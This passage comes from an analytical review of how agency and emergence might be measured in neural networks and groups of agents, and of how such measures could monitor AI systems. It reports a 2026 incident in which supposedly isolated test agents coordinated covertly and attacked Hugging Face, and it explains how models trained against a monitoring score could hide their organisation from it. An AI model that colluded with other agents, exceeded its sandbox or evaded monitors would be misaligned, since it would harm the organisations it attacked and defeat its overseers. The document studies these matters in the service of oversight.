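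Passing this test is weak evidence of agency, since a microphone that automatically adjusts its own gain would qualify. More seriously, the condition may not be necessary. Class II covers a changing internal state with a fixed law, and Class III covers a changing law. But the adaptive memristor's sensitivity also follows fixed equations, so we could equally well call it another internal state. A language model can also be described either way. If the preceding conversation counts as its memory, the model has a fixed rule and can't be an agent, but if the conversation counts as modifying the rule, it might be.

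Kagan and colleagues also classify thermostats inconsistently. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. Their simulated switch follows a regular timer and doesn't respond to its input, so it lacks the feedback that makes thermostats hard to classify.

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposes a score instead of a threshold. His concern is mesa-optimisers, systems that training produces and that pursue objectives of their own. He describes an ideal agent as a balance of two drives. Curiosity leads it to situations that it predicts badly, so that it can learn. Empowerment leads it to situations where its actions have many distinguishable results:

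empowerment = max I(actions; later state)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. Someone at a junction of four roads has 2 bits of empowerment if the roads lead to four different towns, and none if they all lead to the same town.

Kapelko then asks which reward function would make a system behave as it does, rescales that function and the ideal agent's to a standard form, and measures the distance between them. A smaller distance means a more agentic system. To support his choice of ideal agent, he matches each of several goals that are useful for many purposes, such as acquiring resources and self-preservation, with curiosity, empowerment or both.

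He reports no experiments and says that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds". He describes agents as minimising a total that includes empowerment, which would make them avoid control unless empowerment has a negative weight. In practice, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so someone must choose one before there is a single distance to measure. A system that pursues a narrow but harmful goal might also be far from the ideal.

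Kapelko also argues that agency is likely to emerge spontaneously in large models. He calculates that a network with 20 layers and 10¹⁰ parameters could approximate an agentic function to within 10⁻³⁶⁰. But he gets this figure by treating a limit on the best possible approximation as if networks reached it, and even if a good approximation exists, training may not find it.

### Whether goal-directedness can be measured

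Each of these proposals assumes there is a fact about whether a system has a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure this objectively. They criticise, among other work, a behavioural measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which scores how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming it optimises a given goal.

Their examples are variations on the mouse. If the grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks just like searching for cheese. A stone in place of the mouse can't move, so its "behaviour" is also optimal. MacDermott and colleagues' measure handles both cases because it gives a score of zero when a system cannot affect the goal. Kenton and colleagues' test also excludes the stone.

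The problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or any food, or it might want to keep the cheese from other mice. Each of these goals would lead to the same run. An experimenter can distinguish some of them by changing the grid, but there are always finer distinctions left to test. The calculation also becomes much harder with two mice that watch each other, because each mouse's best choice depends on what the other will choose.

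Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside a system. Different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, and a goal may depend partly on the environment, as a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. A second program, trained to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned, did no better than chance.

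This experiment is weaker than the argument around it. Telling apart two classification tasks has little to do with detecting whether a system has a goal, and the work Rajcic and Søgaard criticise examined activity inside networks instead of raw weights. They acknowledge that their choice of program may explain the failure. A simpler check would be to run each network on examples from both tasks and see which it classified correctly.

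The best reply is *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), which was published six months earlier and accepts much of the objection. It argues that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. A frame consists of a boundary around the system, a way to decide whether the system causes its own actions, and standards for what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. Without a standard for meaningful goals, we could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the room to 20°.

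Agency can be relative to a frame and still be measurable, as speed is. Once two investigators agree on the boundary, the candidate goals and the permitted interventions, they can get the same score and check each other's work. But physics has rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues do not yet have such rules for agency, or an agreed way to choose a frame. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency is relative to a frame, arguing that this makes it a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system.

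For monitoring, a fixed frame may be enough. People could come to trust a score for agency, as they did the perturbational complexity index, if it predicts something they can check in new cases, such as whether an agent keeps pursuing a task after being told to stop. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as heuristics if users state the assumptions and apply the measures only where appropriate.

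They would rather watch agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms. Those features also need definitions, so this approach still depends on the choice of frame. It is also less reliable for systems that behave well only when doing so serves their objectives. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behavioural success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because appearing helpful may serve a system's objective even when that objective is wrong. This is a reason to examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

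### What a monitor would do

A monitor based on emergence would be a screening test. Its operators would first choose the parts, the time step and the macro variable. For a single model, the parts might be attention heads and the data might come from checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. For a group, the parts would be agents and the data would come from separate runs. The monitor would then:

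1. Compute the same score for every checkpoint or run.
2. Compare it with a null model and with scores from ordinary runs of the same kind.
3. Send unusually high or low scores to a person or another program for inspection.

The difficulty is that the thing it looks for is probably rare. Suppose agents form a hidden coalition in 10 of 10,000 runs, and the monitor detects 90% of these and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others:

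| | Runs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| With a coalition | 10 | 9 |
| Without a coalition | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 509 |

Fewer than 2% of the alerts would be real, and one coalition would go unnoticed. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.09%. Setting such a strict threshold requires thousands of runs known to be harmless, since even 10,000 would produce only about nine false alarms.

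Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor tests 20 checkpoints of a harmless model, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Successive checkpoints resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but trying several macro variables or time steps would raise it.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent, it would reduce the 509 alerts to about 33, of which eight would be real. A second score computed from the same logs would probably repeat many of the first one's false alarms. A better follow-up would be an experiment like those Kenton and colleagues describe. An investigator could rerun the flagged cases with changed consequences and see whether the agents adapt together. This would be impractical for 10,000 runs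 but might be feasible for 509.

### The incident of July 2026

Monitoring often relies on reading what models write, either in their reasoning before they answer or in messages to one another. Two developments in 2026 made people less confident in this approach. OpenAI reported in September that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that it reveals less about what the model is doing, and a large group of agents carried out an attack.

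In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

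Ordinary mutual information might have been enough here, although a measure of emergence seems a natural fit for a group with an organisation that nobody had assigned. Isolated agents should be statistically independent, apart from the dependence that comes from running on the same model and having similar tasks. An investigator could estimate that dependence by pairing agents from different evaluations, then check whether mutual information is higher between agents in the same evaluation. If the agents copied one another, redundancy would rise, and a monitor looking only for synergy could miss it.

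The methods in earlier sections would also be hard to apply at this scale. A group of 1,200 agents has 719,400 pairs and about 287 million triplets. The 70,000 messages and files average about 58 per agent, which is very little data for estimating how each pair develops over time. Averaging over many pairs would help show that the group as a whole was connected, but would be less useful for identifying who was organising it.

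The score would have been most useful before anyone knew about the message board. Once investigators had the messages, reading them could also reveal what the group was trying to do. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers, a difference that Ψ and EI can't measure.

As of early October 2026, no developer appears to have publicly reported using a measure of emergence as a working monitor, and nobody appears to have published an analysis that applies one to the Hugging Face logs. Such an analysis would be a good first test because investigators already know from other evidence which agents took part in the attack. They could compute a score from the early stages of the attack without using that information, then check whether the score identifies the participants better than a simple count of messages.

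### Training against the score

Many of these scores are differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change to each of a network's weights would affect the scores. Researchers already use Ψ as a training target to find macro variables. A developer could also penalise a high score during training to try to prevent hidden organisation.

The penalty would reward any change that lowers the score, even one that leaves the organisation in place. For example, making the match one of the parts lowered the two coins' Ψ to zero without changing what the coins do. A network could also lower its score by moving information from a combination of units into a single unit, or by spreading it over so many units that a test of pairs or triplets finds nothing.

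If developers repeatedly discard models that score high and continue with those that score low, they select for low scores, though more slowly than a deliberate penalty would. A score is therefore more reliable as a monitor if nobody uses it to train or choose the models it monitors. Developers who act on the score could keep a second measure in reserve, with different parts and a different macro variable, and check whether both have fallen.

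## Where the kinds of evidence disagree, and what tests would decide

Exact calculations, brain scans and measurements in language models all support the modest conclusion that a group of parts can carry information that no single part carries. In both brain scans and language models, such information is relatively most prominent in regions between the system's inputs and outputs. The evidence conflicts on what happens as a system gets better at its task. In the network that learned to add, synergy fell as its answers to new sums improved. In the forecasting network, Ψ fell and then rose while the errors declined steadily. In Riedl's number game, the theory-of-mind instructions made groups' errors more predictable, but those groups had the fewest significant results for synergy between pairs.

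### One name, several quantities

Some of these conflicts are only apparent, because the studies measured different things. Clauw and colleagues calculated the O-information of clusters of units, Rajpal and Goodman calculated Ψ for one macro variable, and Riedl decomposed the information in pairs of agents. One of these quantities can fall while another rises. Ψ, from Rosas's definition of causal emergence, and effective information (EI), from Hoel's theory, also measure different things. The three-bit parity system has a Ψ of 1 bit and no gain in EI, and both figures are correct. Yuan and colleagues make the two sound like rival methods for measuring one thing when they present Rosas's definition as a way round the difficulty of choosing a coarse-graining in Hoel's theory.

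Two studies of synergy in the same system can disagree because the amount depends on which redundancy function they use. Riedl and Rosas work through a rule that defines synergy as the most someone could reveal about a gate's output without revealing anything about either input on its own. For an AND gate, the best message is whether the inputs match. If they differ, the output must be 0, and if they match, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The message reduces the average uncertainty about the output from 0.811 bits to 0.5, so the synergy is 0.311 bits. For the same gate, the minimum mutual information (MMI) rule gives 0.5 bits and another rule gives 0.189 bits. One study could therefore report more than twice as much synergy as another for the same system.

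The choice of parts has a similar effect. If one team studies a language model's attention heads and another studies its layers, they could report opposite trends and both be right.

### Six measures of integrated information

Measures designed to capture the same property also disagree. *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compared six candidate measures of how far a system's parts act together while remaining distinct. The study split every system into equal halves, so the differences came from the measures' definitions and not from where each measure cuts the system.

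Their simplest system has two nodes. The next value of each node is 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus noise. The noise in the two nodes can be unrelated or partly shared, as if it came from a common source. Here are the values of four of the measures, in bits, when the noise is unrelated and when it has a correlation of 0.9:

| Measure | What it counts | Unrelated noise | Shared noise |
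|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Predictive information lost by splitting the system | 0.12 | −0.65 |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by splitting the system | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| Integrated synergy | Synergy between the parts about their joint future | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Causal density | Average flow of information between parts | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Of the other two measures, the one based on decoding the past falls towards zero as the noise becomes more similar, and the geometric one doesn't change. Whether shared noise makes this system more integrated therefore depends on which measure is used.

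Mediano and colleagues argue that a good measure should fall as the noise becomes more similar across the parts, because the parts become less distinct, and should rise as the connections get stronger. Integrated synergy, causal density and the decoding measure meet both conditions in the two-node system, but in an eight-node network integrated synergy rose slightly as the noise became more similar.

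They then compared six wiring patterns for eight nodes. All six measures ranked the fully connected network last, and four ranked a one-way ring first. The rankings in between differed. One network, which earlier researchers had optimised for high Φ, came third on four measures and fifth on two. The order also depended on overall connection strength. The ring had a higher Φ than the optimised networks when the connections were strong, but a lower Φ when they were weaker.

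The agreement about first and last place is less reassuring than it seems, because a much simpler measure, ordinary mutual information between the present and the future, ranked the six networks in exactly the same order as integrated synergy and the geometric measure did.

These simulations used only linear systems with normally distributed noise. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, explain why better simulations would not reveal which measure comes closest to the Φ that the theory of consciousness defines. An approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on the error. Newton's laws approximate a rocket's path because physicists can calculate how far their predictions differ from those of general relativity. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, since no formula connects the two.

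Calculating Φ as the theory defines it requires the probabilities of the next state given only the present one, for every possible way of dividing up the system. Brain activity usually depends on earlier states too, so the theory defines no value of Φ to approximate. Barrett and colleagues therefore describe every measure that researchers have applied to brain data, including the perturbational complexity index, as a proxy. Their criticism carries some weight because the co-authors include Mediano, Rosas and Seth, who helped develop several of the measures.

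### Short recordings

Short recordings, such as those from brain scans, tend to raise estimates of synergy and lower Ψ, so the two scores can disagree even when there is no real effect. Suppose ten agents each guess "high" or "low" at random in every round and ignore one another, and the macro variable is also random with two values. All the true scores are zero. Over 200 rounds, however, chance patterns give any two agents about 0.02 bits of apparent synergy under MMI and lower Ψ by about 0.03 bits. An investigator who didn't correct for this could report that the group has synergy but fails the Ψ test.

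Finer measurement makes the problem worse. If the agents choose between "high", "middle" and "low", a pair has nine possible states instead of four, and a table of present and next states has 81 cells instead of 16. The same 200 rounds now give nearly 0.2 bits of apparent synergy, about ten times as much as with two levels. A study that switches from two levels to three can therefore find more synergy just because of the switch.

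Riedl and Rosas recommend correcting for this bias and reporting how the result changes with the amount of data. They also warn that differences in how much the parts vary can look like differences in synergy. If one group's agents change their guesses often and another's rarely do, the first group has more information to share, whatever the agents do with it. Dividing by the total information helps, as does using a separate null model for each group.

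### What the observer already knows

If emergence depends on the observer, that would be a deeper reason for disagreement. Abrahão and Zenil (2022) argue in *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* that some emergence does. Instead of entropy, they use algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence.

A sequence can have high entropy even when a short program generates it. For example, writing the whole numbers in order gives 123456789101112 and so on. In the long run, every digit and every short block of digits appears as often as in a random sequence, so an entropy calculated from those frequencies is as high as it can be. But a few lines of code can produce the whole sequence. The digits look like noise to someone who doesn't know the rule, even though it makes each one predictable.

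In Abrahão and Zenil's theory, an observer is a system that can compute and has a formal theory, which is its stock of rules and facts. A system's behaviour is emergent for that observer if it contains much more algorithmic information than the formal theory can account for. Whether behaviour is emergent therefore depends only on the observer's formal theory. Abrahão and Zenil prove that the programming language, errors in observation and the computation needed to process the data make no difference.

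They also prove an exception. If a system's algorithmic information grows fast enough and without limit, every fixed theory eventually fails to predict its behaviour, so the behaviour becomes emergent for all observers. They give two models with this property, one of evolution and one of a network whose parts interact. The result holds only in the limit. For any finite stretch of the behaviour, some observer may still be able to predict it. Because a recording is finite, it can't show that a system has this property.

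The proofs cover deterministic, computable systems, so they don't apply directly to EI or Ψ, which are mostly used for systems with randomness. Two people who choose the same parts, macro variable and distribution of states will calculate the same Ψ, whatever else they know. But their knowledge affects which macro variable they choose. In the three-bit system, someone who thinks of parity finds 1 bit, while someone who tries only the individual bits finds nothing. Both calculations are correct, so investigators should fix their choices before they see the results.

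### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have already had a similar argument about the "emergent abilities" of language models that Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022. On the relevant tests, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. According to McKenzie, Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples, and notes that other researchers saw a safety problem, because dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

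In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, a model gets each digit right with the same probability, and its errors are independent. If the test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady progress on the digits looks like this:

| Accuracy per digit | Completely correct answers |
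|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate this jump, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers completely right will score zero on about 90% of tests with 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many of the jumps disappeared when they analysed the same outputs with a continuous score or better statistics.

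Later work still finds some jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a reply by Du and colleagues, who compared models by training loss (the average error in predicting the next token) instead of size. They found that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. This is evidence that a fault in any one score did not cause the change, though measures calculated from the same text are likely to change together.

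*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a less dramatic explanation of emergent abilities, which is that larger models are simply better at using examples in a prompt and following instructions, and that these skills improve predictably. It also notes that some studies call an ability emergent merely because nobody trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Sharp changes also appear in continuous scores, in losses on single examples and in models' internal representations during training. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

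Riedl and Rosas's kind of emergence depends on how information is measured, though not on how performance is scored. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the metric while keeping the outputs the same. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* similarly corrected the measure for schools of fish, and their score rose from about zero to clearly positive on the same recordings. A criterion such as "Ψ above zero" can also make a small, gradual change look like the onset of emergence, much as all-or-nothing marking does.

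### Five rungs of evidence

Riedl and Rosas sort claims about synergy by how much the evidence establishes. Their ladder has five rungs:

1. Detection finds a score above what would arise without the effect.
2. Localisation identifies the parts responsible.
3. Causal identification changes something at random and observes the result.
4. Control uses such a change to steer the system.
5. Prediction forecasts results that nobody has yet seen.

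They place the synergistic core of language models and the groups of agents on the fourth rung, because researchers trained the core selectively and steered the groups with instructions. Their account of human–AI pairs stops at the third rung. They list only conjectures for all three on the fifth. Reaching a high rung doesn't prove that synergy was responsible. For example, ablating the synergistic heads showed that the heads mattered, but not why.

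The following tests would help to decide which measures deserve trust:

| Test | Rung | Already run | Still worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of known structure | Detection, localisation | Gliders, flocks and logic gates | A blind version |
| One computation on two substrates | Detection | Separate studies of different systems | An automaton and a network that imitates it |
| Harmless relabelling | Detection | Small worked examples | Trained networks |
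| Null models | Detection | Brain scans and groups of agents | Heads from separately trained models |
| Interventions | Causal identification, control | Ablation, selective training, simulated molecules | Closely matched controls |
| Prediction beyond baselines | Prediction | Simulated molecules | Training runs and groups of agents |

### Blind recovery of known structure

Riedl and Rosas recommend checking that the software gives the right answers for simple logic gates. This catches programming errors, but the people running the check know what to expect. In a blind version, one team would build 100 systems, half of them with a hidden larger-scale structure, and give a second team only the recordings. Jansma and Hoel's systems of cycles would suit the structured half, since the designer chooses the number of macrostates. The unstructured half should include difficult cases, such as parts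 that persist but don't affect one another.

The second team would use the measure to sort recordings of the systems into two equal groups, those with structure and those without. If the team had plenty of data and still sorted fewer than 60 correctly, which is little better than guessing, the measure would have failed at detection. If the measure picked out the right systems but the wrong parts of them, it would have failed at localisation.

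### The same computation on two substrates

A network can learn to imitate the Game of Life by taking a board as input and producing the next board as output. The useful comparison is between the automaton's cells and the network's hidden units. Comparing the boards would be pointless, because a perfect imitation produces identical boards, which must get the same score.

The network would need to get the whole board right at every step. Even if it got 99.9% of cells right, it would make a mistake on a 225-cell board about once every five steps, and a single wrong cell can destroy a glider.

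Investigators would then compare boards that contain gliders with boards that have the same number of scattered live cells. If a measure scored the glider boards higher in the automaton but lower in the network, it would not be tracking the computation that the automaton and the network share. Supporters of Ψ could reply that changing the parts changes the question, which is true in Rosas's theory. But they would then have to stop using Ψ to compare brains with language models, whose parts differ at least as much.

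### Stability under harmless relabelling

Reordering a network's units, or swapping the labels 0 and 1, should never change a score. Other changes are harder to classify. Replacing one unit with two identical copies, each with half of the original's outgoing weight, leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the sign of Ψ. Suppose a macro variable carries 1 bit about its own future, and the amounts that the individual units carry about that future add up to 0.8 bits, including 0.3 from the unit to be copied. After the copying, Ψ counts those 0.3 bits twice and falls from 0.2 to −0.1.

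The fully corrected version of Ψ under MMI passes this test because it subtracts only the contribution of the most informative unit. EI has a weakness similar to that of the original Ψ, as the chain with 999 wandering states showed.

Some people would say that a copy changes the organisation because it provides a backup, so the two sides would have to agree in advance which changes are harmless. A measure would fail if one of those harmless changes reversed its ranking of two systems.

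### Comparison with null models

Each null model should remove one possible explanation and leave the others in place. For attention heads, an investigator could pair records from different replies, but this would remove the effects of their shared text as well as any interaction between them.

An investigator could train two copies of a model from different random starting points, give both the same text, and pair heads from one with heads from the other. The paired heads would respond to the same words but couldn't affect each other. If these pairs showed the same peak in the middle layers, the synergistic core would not be evidence of interaction between heads. If the peak disappeared, that would rule out the most obvious alternative explanations.

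### Interventions on what the measure selects

An ablation test needs a comparison group that matches the selected parts in everything except their synergy score. The investigator should compare heads within the same layer and match them for output length and for how much information each carries on its own. If removing the high-synergy heads did no more damage than removing their matches, the synergy score would not help identify important heads beyond what the matched properties already explain.

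To test whether synergy affects performance, researchers could change it directly. They could train several networks to the same accuracy, penalising synergy in half of them, and then give all of them an unfamiliar task that requires combining information. If the penalised networks did just as well and their synergy was still low, synergy would not be necessary for that ability. Researchers would need to measure synergy again because the penalty might only have hidden it.

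### Prediction beyond cheap baselines

The hardest test for a measure of emergence or organisation is to predict something that simpler quantities miss. Training loss is an obvious baseline, since Du and colleagues found that it already indicates when some abilities appear. Other baselines include the size of the weights, ordinary mutual information and, for groups of agents, the number of messages.

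Researchers could start 200 training runs, take measurements during the first fifth of each run, and use them to forecast which networks will eventually generalise. They would use 100 of the runs to fit two forecasting models, one with the baselines alone and one that adds the emergence score, and compare the models' forecasts on the other 100. If the score raised the number of correct forecasts only from 80 to 81, chance could explain the improvement.

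Riedl and Rosas have stated several predictions precisely enough to test. One is that during grokking, the O-information of the hidden units should change from positive to negative as accuracy on new examples jumps. A smooth drift alongside training accuracy would count against this. The results of Clauw and colleagues cast doubt on the prediction but do not yet refute it, because they recorded the extremes over many groups of clusters rather than one value for the whole layer.

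Another prediction concerns questions that people find easy but language models get wrong. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance suggests walking, and the reader has to combine it with the purpose of the trip to see that the car has to go too. Riedl and Rosas define a question's "synergistic depth" as the amount of synergy its facts carry about the answer. They predict that models' accuracy will fall as depth increases, even among questions that people rate as equally difficult. If depth made no difference among such questions, the prediction would be wrong. For a fair test, someone not involved in running the models would have to list the facts in each question and choose the redundancy function beforehand.
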